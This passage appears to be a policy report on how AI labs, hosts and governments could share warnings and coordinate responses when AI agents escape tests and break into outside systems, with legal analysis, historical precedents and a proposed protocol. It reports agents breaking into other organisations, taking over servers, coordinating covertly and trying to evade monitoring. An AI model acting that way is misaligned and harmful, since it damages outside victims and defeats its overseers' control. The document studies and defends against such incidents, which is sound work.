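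The July attack on Hugging Face would fit the agreement more easily, because OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws and coordinated in large numbers, which other labs would want to know about. The Irregular fault was less impressive but more urgent for a lab that used Irregular, because that lab needed to know its test machines were online. A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that the agreement did not cover this information, since it concerns a contractor's network settings.

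A cautious lawyer might also advise against passing a warning on. Suppose Anthropic told Microsoft through the Forum which server addresses a group of escaped agents was using, and Microsoft found those addresses in the logs of a hospital that rents Microsoft's machines. The nine permitted uses cover improving Microsoft's own defences, but none plainly covers telling the hospital. Microsoft should tell the hospital anyway, and the Forum could remove the doubt by adding notifying victims as a tenth use.

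The Forum could deal with the first gap just as easily, by adding a fourth category for incidents in which a member's own system acted against outsiders. Members would find this harder to accept, because reporting an escaped agent means admitting that their own controls failed, whereas a jailbreak usually reflects an attacker's ingenuity.

The labs are readier to cooperate against a common opponent. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Forum against "distillation" (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers) by Chinese companies. Distillation costs all three companies money, and it doesn't embarrass any of them. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, described the plan as turning foes into friends.

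### Three newer channels

Three other schemes might fill the gaps.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it covers | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | None published | In use since 2025 |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Organisations that choose to join | Security incidents involving commercial or open AI systems | 72 hours to tell customers; four business days to tell the exchange; 30 days to publish | Draft for comment in August 2026 |
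| AI-ISAC | AI companies and the US government | Cybersecurity threats linked to AI | None set | No launch date in February 2026 |
| White House coordination group | AI developers and providers of essential services | Software flaws that AI systems find | None announced | Announced in July 2026 |

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, comes closest to what the Irregular case needed. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 members, wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation published it on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The exchange would collect reports, share them with affected organisations, look for common causes and publish recommendations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the drafters included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, one of which had recently been a victim.

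Under SAFE's deadlines, Anthropic would have had until 30 July to report the break-ins it identified on 24 July. That was the day it went public, so the rule would have changed little. Google would have had to tell the exchange in early August, about six weeks before its announcement. If the 30-day limit ran from the day Google heard from Irregular, a preliminary public report would have been due around the end of August.

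The draft has weaknesses. Its fastest deadline is for telling customers whose data may have leaked, but the organisations that Claude and Gemini broke into may not have been anyone's customers. Members may also delay a public report for security, legal or investigative reasons, and a reluctant company could interpret those reasons broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most publicly known incidents, did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, and without them its members would learn about many incidents from the news.

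An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a members' body through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. In July 2025 the White House proposed an AI-ISAC, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Seven months later, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the department's cybersecurity agency, called it a "pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen did not want the centre to duplicate what companies already had, which is a sensible worry, but the Forum's channel is small enough to leave plenty of room for another.

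The coordination group has moved faster because it has a narrower job. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House announced it in July. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a forum in which AI developers and companies such as banks, hospitals and energy networks tell each other about software flaws that AI has found, to avoid duplicating work. The group could have handled the flaws OpenAI's agents found in JFrog's software, but it has no obvious role when an agent gets into a company by guessing a password.

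Rival labs would also have to choose which reports to send one another, because nobody would read them all. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken questionable steps, such as escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. Many came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm.

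In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to Congress in June, the Forum's director asks for channels that favour useful signals over volume. For escaped agents, a workable test for sharing would be whether the same cause could exist at another lab. A fault in a shared contractor, software package or public benchmark would pass even if it had caused no damage. A strange decision by one unreleased model usually wouldn't, unless the lab had traced it to a training method that others use.

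### Competition law

Competition law is the most official-sounding reason for labs to stay silent. It forbids rivals from making agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can help them restrict it. For example, if two labs told each other what they planned to charge next month, they could keep their prices high without signing anything.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause competition problems. Such information is usually technical, like the address of an attacking server. As FDD points out, the statement doesn't cover information that could reveal important business details or affect prices, but a warning about a runaway agent seldom contains that kind of information.

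As a rough guide, an AI lab can probably tell a rival which addresses an agent used, which software flaw it exploited and how to detect it, but it should leave out prices, customer lists, release dates and spending on chips. Cases in between are harder. In September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It could make that decision alone, but if it had first asked Anthropic and Google to pause too, a court might have seen three competitors agreeing to delay their products, however good their reasons.

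Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. Later in 2014 it sent such a letter to CyberPoint, a security company that wanted to run an exchange for cyberattack data. The Department did not plan to object, partly because the members would not be exchanging prices or similar information. The Forum's members could ask for the same assurance about sharing information on escaped agents.

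In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and did not replace them at the time. FDD called for a new opinion on distillation in April 2026, and in June Meserole asked Congress to clarify what companies can share under competition and export control law. Both requests suggest that the industry had not received an answer it considered adequate. Export control law is relevant because explaining a technical detail to a foreign colleague can count as an export.

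The uncertainty is a fair reason to involve a lawyer in designing an exchange, but not to withhold a specific warning. A warning such as "Check whether your Irregular test machines can reach the internet" has no commercial content. The Forum has also had more than a year to work out its legal arrangements, which it says protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

#### The 2015 information-sharing law

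The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some sharing more protection than guidance can. It lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures without breaking federal competition law, and it protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act does not protect price-fixing or exchanges about customers and future competitive plans.

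An AI agent's attack would probably qualify as a threat under the Act, which defines a threat by its effect on a computer system and does not require a human attacker. The indicators could include the agent's code, the flaw it exploited and the addresses it used. An explanation of why training had made the model prone to cheating probably wouldn't count as an indicator, although another lab might find it more useful than any indicator.

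Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress later revived it through temporary extensions, the last of which ran to 30 September 2026. The Act protects what a company shares after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Labs can hardly build a permanent exchange on a law that is extended a few months at a time. FDD wants a long-term renewal that explicitly covers sharing between AI companies. Such a renewal would also be a good opportunity to cover information about the behaviour of the companies' own agents.

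### Lawsuits and legal privilege

A lab may also stay quiet because the people its agent harmed could sue. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action, and none answered. If a lab tells competitors that its staff ignored an alert, a victim's lawyers may be able to obtain the message and question the people who received it.

Legal privilege makes the problem worse. American law generally lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, and it gives some protection to material prepared for a lawsuit. A company can lose the first protection by showing those communications to outsiders. These rules give companies a reason to have their lawyers hire the investigators, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, and then to restrict who sees the findings.

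Hiring investigators through lawyers doesn't always keep their report confidential. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give the customers suing it a report by the security company Mandiant. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar one anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators. Lawyers who know the case will be reluctant to send an incident report to a rival lab.

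Legal privilege protects communications but doesn't cover the underlying facts. A victim can ask in court whether a test machine was connected to the internet, whatever the lab has told its competitors. So a lab can send another lab the facts it needs and keep its own lawyers' views about blame private. The warning should come from an engineer and not discuss who was careless.

A dated warning still carries some risk because it shows when the lab knew about a fault. This may embarrass the lab if it then took three weeks to tell the victims. The lab should tell the victims first, which would avoid most of that embarrassment.

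The 2015 Act preserves privilege when a company shares information with the federal government, but it has no equivalent provision for information sent to a competitor. Congress could add one for safety warnings. That provision should not protect the sender from a lawsuit over the original harm, because a careless lab could then limit its liability by sending a warning.

### Trade secrets

A detailed account of an incident can reveal how a lab trains its models, how it monitors them and what it is about to release, some of which is valuable. OpenAI kept information about its main research model's training out of the outside reviewers' article on the July agents. It would presumably be even less willing to give that information to Google.

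Most urgent warnings don't need to include details of how a model is built. Anthropic's post of 30 July described the open internet connection, the prompt's false statement that there was none, and the clash of names. Those details were enough for another lab to check its own tests, and they revealed almost nothing about how to build Claude.

The objection is stronger when training caused the misbehaviour. Suppose a lab discovers that a new way of rewarding its models for finishing difficult tasks also makes them much more likely to break into other systems. The method might be worth billions of dollars, and other labs may be about to discover it. The lab could describe the behaviour and offer a test for it without describing the method in full. Labs whose models fail the test would know to look at their recent training. They would learn less than they would from a complete explanation, but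 the first lab is far more likely to agree to share this much.

### Regulators and demands for documents

Companies also worry that regulators will see what they tell each other, and the FTC recently gave them a reason to. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

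Such an investigation might uncover documents like a frank message to a competitor about an escaped agent. Anthropic said that the investigation could impose significant costs and force changes to its models' design. A lab that expects this may write less down and share less.

The FTC also has a good case for seeing what labs tell each other, because its job is to find out whether companies have misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and it can't do that from press releases. Google stayed silent for seven weeks, which shows how much a company may leave out when disclosure is voluntary. If a lab told its customers that its agents were safe while telling its rivals that they weren't, the FTC should be able to see both messages.

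Under formal reporting rules, a regulator may receive an incident report without other labs learning of a fault they share. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face incident met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI believes present rules don't reliably turn incidents into safety improvements across the industry.

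Aviation has reduced the fear of punishment while keeping some penalties. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator normally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for accidental violations they report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

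Something similar could work for labs. A regulator could promise not to fine a lab on the basis of a warning it promptly gave another lab. The regulator could still punish the break-in if it learned about it in another way. The promise would cover most of the episodes Mills describes, but not attacks that caused serious harm, just as the aviation scheme excludes accidents.

American companies have lost one protection for talking to officials. From 2006, the Department of Homeland Security ran the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies in important industries discuss security threats with the government in private. Its meetings were exempt from a 1972 law that requires many federal advisory groups to meet in public. The department closed the council in March 2025 and has since moved to replace it, but the exemption ended with the old council. Labs can still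 call each other, but the loss makes them more cautious about joining large meetings with officials, which is how an AI-ISAC would probably do some of its work.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

An agreement between companies to share information depends on individual employees using it. The engineer who first sees an agent's messages in a log may know someone at another lab who should be told, but may also worry that calling them could end their own career.

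OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has made that worry more realistic. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

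Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, or it will stop trusting its staff with them. But a company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. The dispute doesn't directly concern what employees may tell a competitor, because METR is an outside evaluator, but calling a competitor would look worse to most employers. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss people.

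Clearer rules would help no matter which account is correct. Each lab could authorize a few people to warn other labs at any hour, give them a written list of what they can disclose without further approval, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. An engineer who saw something alarming would then only need to reach one of those people. OpenAI could more easily prove a real breach, and its staff would have less reason to suspect a pretext.

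### Free riding and trust in ISACs

Other industries have been trying to solve these problems for more than 25 years. American banks and other financial firms set up one of the first Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs) in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to share information about threats. Members report what they have seen, and staff check the reports, remove the sender's name if necessary and pass them on.

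These centres can work well when everyone faces the same attacker. When hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks attacked early were able to tell the others what to expect. The banks had competed for customers for decades, but none of them gained much when another's website failed, because customers might lose confidence in all of them.

Information-sharing groups often suffer from free riding, because each member would like to receive the others' warnings without writing its own. The supply of warnings can also be fragile. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the US government's automated exchange system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency had stopped contributing.

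Free riding should be easier to control in the Forum because it has only six members, so each can notice what the others contribute. Suppose each lab learns one useful thing a year, worth $1 million to each of the other five, and sharing it costs the lab $2 million in legal work and embarrassment. If everyone shares, each lab receives $5 million in benefits, for a net gain of $3 million a year. A lab that stays silent gains the full $5 million a year until the others notice and exclude it.

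If a lab values next year's money at 90% of this year's, permanent cooperation is worth $30 million to it. Staying silent would be worth more only if the other labs had less than about a 7% chance of noticing the silence each year, so even weak scrutiny should keep the labs sharing information.

Now suppose sharing costs $4 million, because the lab has to admit that its own agent attacked a stranger. Cooperation is then worth only $10 million, and the chance of detection must be at least 44% a year to deter silence. Silence about an escaped agent is also harder to detect than silence about a jailbreak. Other labs can find the same jailbreak and ask why nobody mentioned it, but they can't look through a competitor's logs.

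The example leaves out some reasons to be honest, including conscience and the fear of a later scandal. It still helps explain why the Forum can report success in sharing information about jailbreaks, while there is no sign that its members used the channel to share information about the Irregular break-ins. To encourage sharing about escaped agents, the members would have to make it less risky and burdensome, for example through legal protection and short factual warnings, or make unreported incidents easier to discover. Contractors such as Irregular and outside investigators such as Transluce already do some of this detection work.

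Many ISACs also encourage reports by hiding who sent them. That works in an industry with thousands of firms, but it would be nearly useless among six labs. If an anonymous report described 1,200 agents exchanging messages during a cybersecurity test, the other five labs could probably guess whose agents they were, especially if one recognised the benchmark. The labs would have to rely instead on rules about how recipients may use the information, and on their experience of whether the others follow those rules.

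Staff who have exchanged a dozen minor warnings, without anyone leaking one to a journalist or a sales team, are more likely to trust each other with a serious one. The Forum's members could start with harmless faults in shared software and contractors, which are easy to admit and common enough to provide practice.

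## Helping to contain another developer's system

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from which to reconstruct the July attack. A person reading one event a minute would have needed about seven working weeks, so Hugging Face used AI models instead. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

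The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It ran the model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The providers of the blocked models had no arrangement for giving victims access, and probably never decided to refuse them.

### What outsiders can contribute

A company that helps does some of the work of an incident that belongs to someone else. Its help can take several forms.

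| Form of help | What the helper does | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Checks its own logs for traces of the attack, to establish whose agent it is | Staff time, and the discovery that its own system is responsible |
| Usable models | Lets investigators analyse attack material that its filters normally block | An attacker may pose as an investigator |
| Staff or computing power | Sends specialists, or provides machines for the analysis | Trade secrets may leak in either direction |
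| Blocking | Refuses the agent's connections and closes the accounts it uses on the helper's own services | Innocent users may lose access |
| Pausing similar work | Stops tests or training that may have the same fault | Delay, and suspicion of collusion |

A lab has a stronger duty to search its records when asked than to lend its engineers. A security firm could often replace the engineers, but only OpenAI, for example, can search OpenAI's logs. In July, record searches would have been the most useful help, because it took a week to establish whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A search that finds nothing also helps, since investigators can then concentrate on other labs.

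Blocking doesn't require anyone's permission either. A link-shortening service that learns agents are storing stolen data in its links can delete the links without knowing who built the agents, though it should keep a copy for the investigators.

### Giving investigators a model that works

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before anything goes wrong. This avoids the filters and keeps stolen passwords inside the company. It is good advice for a company with spare chips. One reader commented under the notice to ask whether the advice was any use to smaller firms, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2. But somebody has to set those machines up, and a clinic under attack may have nobody who can. A cloud host could lend the clinic a machine with an open-weight model already installed, which would cost the host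 little and reveal none of its secrets.

The labs whose models blocked requests also have obligations. A lab that sells its model for security work invites customers to rely on it, and some will stop maintaining other tools. The lab should at least tell customers which requests it will block and let them obtain clearance before they need it. Hugging Face sent the providers feedback but did not ask them to remove their safeguards.

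Some programmes of this kind already existed in July. OpenAI had launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for whole teams. Anthropic had opened a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals in April, alongside its restricted release of the Mythos models. Hugging Face's notice does not name the providers that blocked it or mention whether the company had applied to any such programme. An application that takes days to review is little use to someone who discovers during an emergency that they need access.

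A company could instead register three or four investigators in advance, and the lab could confirm them by calling a number it already had. Their extra access would start when they opened an incident and end after three days unless they renewed it. It would cover reading and explaining attack code but not writing new attacks, so a criminal who stole an investigator's account would gain fairly little. If a victim had never registered, a national CERT could vouch for it within the hour.

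Investigators would still have a reason to keep an independent model. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model in July, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it. That might have helped OpenAI recognise its agents sooner, but victims don't usually want a possible defendant to hold the evidence. The model investigators use might also be the one that carried out the attack, a problem the outside reviewers of the July incident had when they used GPT-5.6 Sol.

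### The Conficker Working Group

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers, eventually millions of them. Every day each infected machine calculated the same list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to control all the machines. But once researchers had worked out how the list was calculated, they could register the addresses first.

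In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition to do this systematically. It included competing security companies such as Symantec and F-Secure, academic researchers, the registries that run domain endings such as ".org", and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system. Nobody could order the members to do anything. Most of them helped by taking steps they could already take on their own systems.

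The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across more than 100 country-code domains. The group had only weeks to persuade registries to block them, and it largely succeeded. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April the author used that route to install software for sending spam and selling fake virus protection.

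A review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security later said the group's main success was keeping the author from taking control of the infected machines, and its main failure was being unable to clean them. Millions were still infected when the review came out in 2011. The review also criticised the US government for contributing so little.

The response to Conficker is evidence that competitors can work together quickly when each has a small, clear job and none has to open its systems to the others. It is weaker evidence that blocking can end an incident. The worm's author needed weeks to write a new version, while an AI agent that loses one relay may find another within an hour. Blocking can slow the agent down, but someone still has to find the developer or host that can stop the model.

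### The nuclear conventions of 1986

The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Within five months, governments agreed on two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to report a nuclear accident at once if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and could endanger people in another country. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident to the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. Each country must also name a contact who is available at all times.

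The Convention on Assistance covers the help itself, and several of its rules would suit AI labs:

- A country that receives a request must promptly answer whether it can help, but it doesn't have to say yes.
- The country that asked for help directs the work on its territory, while the helpers keep a person in charge of their own staff and equipment.
- Both sides must protect confidential information they learn along the way.
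- Either side can end the arrangement by giving written notice.

Brazil used the assistance arrangements in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Foreign specialists helped treat the victims, four of whom died.

Notification has been less reliable when a country does not want to admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Later research pointed to a nuclear site in Russia's southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility.

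AI labs have the same temptation to stay silent, and they may also not know that anything has gone wrong. A reactor's operator usually knows about a serious accident, but OpenAI could not have asked for help in July with an intrusion it didn't know about. A treaty or agreement for AI would therefore have to let the victim ask for help as well.

### Plans for AI emergencies

The labs' published safety policies mostly cover prevention. They set out which tests a model must pass and what the lab will do if the model proves dangerous. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies offer little help once prevention has failed, when labs, hosts and governments may be discussing the problem together for the first time.

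Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of a lab. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, and access to the details could be restricted.

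Such a comparison might catch plans that block each other, as in this invented example. Suppose a host plans to suspend a lab's agents only after the lab confirms that it has lost control of them. The lab plans to confirm this only after seeing the host's network records, which the host releases only after a suspension. Each step sounds reasonable, but together they prevent the host from ever suspending the agents.

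The authority would not command anyone during an incident, but it could make companies pay for breaking their promises. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared themselves occurred. This gives them a reason to declare a vague trigger or one that will never occur. Mengesha would counter that by rewarding better plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power, which would depend heavily on how well the authority could judge the plans.

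Mengesha argues that companies don't already do this because the company that prepares for an emergency pays for it while everyone benefits. Uncertainty about what others will do makes this worse. In experiments where players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when they don't know how much is needed.

Somani and colleagues start at an earlier stage, because governments and companies do not yet agree on the warning signs of a loss of control. They want governments to work with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write and practise escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would consider compulsory reporting and keep better track of computing resources. These proposals leave containment mainly to the developer, which is reasonable as long as the developer knows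 about the incident and can still act.

Specialists seem to consider response plans cost-effective but not a top priority. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. Coordinated response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance. Three of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, the contractor in the spring break-ins. They disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations, but they do not list response plans among their examples.

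#### From isolation to cutting the power

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* deals with much worse events, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It sorts possible measures into three classes by severity. The mildest class includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches. The middle class includes shutting down parts of the network and denying the AI system computing power, possibly in several countries at once. In the most severe class, governments might shut down electricity and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

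Automatic measures for accidents could be ready in advance with little political difficulty, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Measures against a hostile AI system would need authorisation at the national security level. A host might therefore carry out the shutdown of a hostile system, but it would not make that decision itself.

The framework also distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it. If a host restores service while dormant copies survive on other machines, the incident may restart. Outside helpers should therefore keep their blocks in place until someone has checked for copies, even after the developer reports that it has stopped the agents.

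The framework deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident and confirm that it is real. Those steps took most of the time in July. Once OpenAI had decided to stop the test runs, stopping them was comparatively easy.

#### When to involve other countries

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The outcome is escalation, an alert, or neither. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, call for escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet. The idea comes from the international health rules, which require a report of even a single case of smallpox.

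In a test on ten cases, the criteria produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. The only loss-of-control case, in which an agent acted strategically against what people wanted, led to an alert.

The July attack is hard to classify. OpenAI stopped its agents when it tried, but for about ten days it had not known they were attacking outsiders. The case needs immediate escalation if that counts as a loss of control, and probably an alert if it doesn't, because other labs could have had the same weakness. Nobody had enough information to decide this on 13 July, since Hugging Face knew about the damage and OpenAI knew about the tests. Gomez and colleagues point out that a threshold is useless if it depends on data that no one holds.

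Their rule for combining related incidents would have been more useful in the spring. The break-ins during Irregular's tests each looked minor, but they had a common cause. Assessing them together would have revealed a fault affecting four of the world's leading labs.

The criteria sort incidents without giving anybody the power to respond to them. A government would still need someone abroad to call.

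### A line between Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) uses the Cold War as a model. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to send urgent messages home by commercial telegraph. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct link the next year, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

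In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an AI system in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to work together. Ruhl also recognized that the main weakness of a hotline is that the other side may not answer. China ignored existing crisis lines during the 2023 dispute over its balloon.

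Two years later, the idea became policy. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan that excluded chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

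The two announcements used different terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version has "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but neither term specifies which incidents officials should report.

Bessent said in November that the US-China talks in Shenzhen would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents and that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either country could use the channel to warn the other about its own models. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not explained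 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

China has written down some of its domestic procedure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines from September 2025 that set four severity levels and ten incident categories for generative AI services. The national emergency plan also lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. If the two countries agreed which Chinese level corresponds to a "serious" incident, officials would not have to argue about it during an emergency.

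The channel connects governments, so a company would have to go through its own government. If a Chinese lab's agents were attacking an American hospital, the hospital would call a US agency, the agency would alert the Chinese government, and the Chinese government would find the lab. Because each step takes time, the hospital should also contact the company hosting the attacking machines, which may be able to stop the attack sooner.

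### The planned standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

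Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its rules would cover how labs test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who can qualify as an outside auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order stalled within the Trump administration.

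李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models in the first round of assessments.

This remit covers the time before an incident and the report afterwards, but no reported function covers the incident itself. The three companies could fill part of that gap by copying more of FINRA's rules, which require every member firm to give FINRA two emergency contacts and maintain a plan for serious disruptions. The companies would find it far easier to agree on a list of contacts than on a testing standard.

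The body would still be a poor choice to run an emergency response, because it would leave out the hosts, some of the labs whose agents might be involved, and victims such as Hugging Face. Its founders would also be judging incidents at their own companies. It could instead write the rules for cooperation and check that members practise them, while a public CERT coordinates the response.

### A minimal protocol

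The following protocol uses only things that labs and hosts could agree to without a new law. The time limits are illustrative.

1. **Contacts.** Each company gives the national CERT two people who can start a search of its records at any hour.
2. **Trigger.** A company reports if an AI agent has broken into its systems, or if its own agents have taken over a machine or reached the internet without permission. It doesn't need to know who built the agent or whether it has done any damage.
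3. **Records search.** The CERT sends the other companies a short list of traces, such as server names, account names and times. Within six hours, each answers "yes", "no" or "we can't tell yet", and preserves anything it finds.
4. **Coordinator.** The CERT keeps the list of tasks and decides whom to ask for what. The victim stays in charge of its own systems and the developer, once known, of stopping its agents. If the developer doesn't respond, the CERT asks the host to act.
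5. **End point.** The case closes when the developer has stopped the agents, companies have cancelled the stolen passwords, every known victim has heard, and a week has passed without new activity. The helpers then delete confidential material that they don't need to keep.

Responders need to preserve evidence early because people soon start to defend their first explanation. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post offered as an early proposal, devotes the first six hours to securing logs and recording what happened separately from what it might mean. Under this proposal, officials decide on the second day whether to warn similar labs. That timing may suit a worrying test result, but it is too late for an attack in progress.

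The protocol would also take little staff time. If 20 companies each spent three hours on each of two searches a week, the total would be about 6,200 hours a year, or the work of three or four full-time employees across all of them.

### July 2026 under the protocol

OpenAI would have had to make the first report on 5 July, when its responders found that test agents had taken control of one of its servers. A search that day would probably have found no attack on Hugging Face, because none had started. But the CERT would have had an open case and the server's name.

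Hugging Face would have made its own report on or soon after 13 July. The CERT could then have compared the two reports.

| Delay | What happened | Under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| From the agents' first use of the Modal program to the theft of data | About 44 hours | No change, unless Modal or its customer noticed the agents |
| From Hugging Face's detection to identifying OpenAI | About a week, ending on 20 July | Possibly less than a day |
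| Stopping OpenAI's test runs | 19 July | Possibly 14 July |
| Modal's confirmation that agents had used a customer's program | 28 July | A search request by about 14 July, if the traces included the program's address |

Identifying OpenAI sooner would not have saved Hugging Face's data, because the intrusion was over by the end of 13 July. It would probably have prevented the further break-ins at OpenAI that set off the alert on 19 July. Other victims could also have learned of the intrusion roughly a week earlier, and hosts would have had more time to save their logs before routine deletion.

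These estimates assume that Hugging Face already had a useful trace when it made its report. If it did not find the name of OpenAI's server until 16 July, the protocol would have saved about three days instead of six.

The protocol could not have made anyone notice the attack sooner. The agents worked over a weekend, when Hugging Face was slower to respond. The messages between agents that OpenAI's responders found after the alert on 27 June would not have met the trigger. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, believing it had dealt with the problem. A coordinator might have asked what else the agents could get through, but would have had to rely on OpenAI for the answer.

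Any replay also benefits from hindsight. On 14 July the CERT might have had a dozen other reports open, and the server's name might have been one of several hundred traces.

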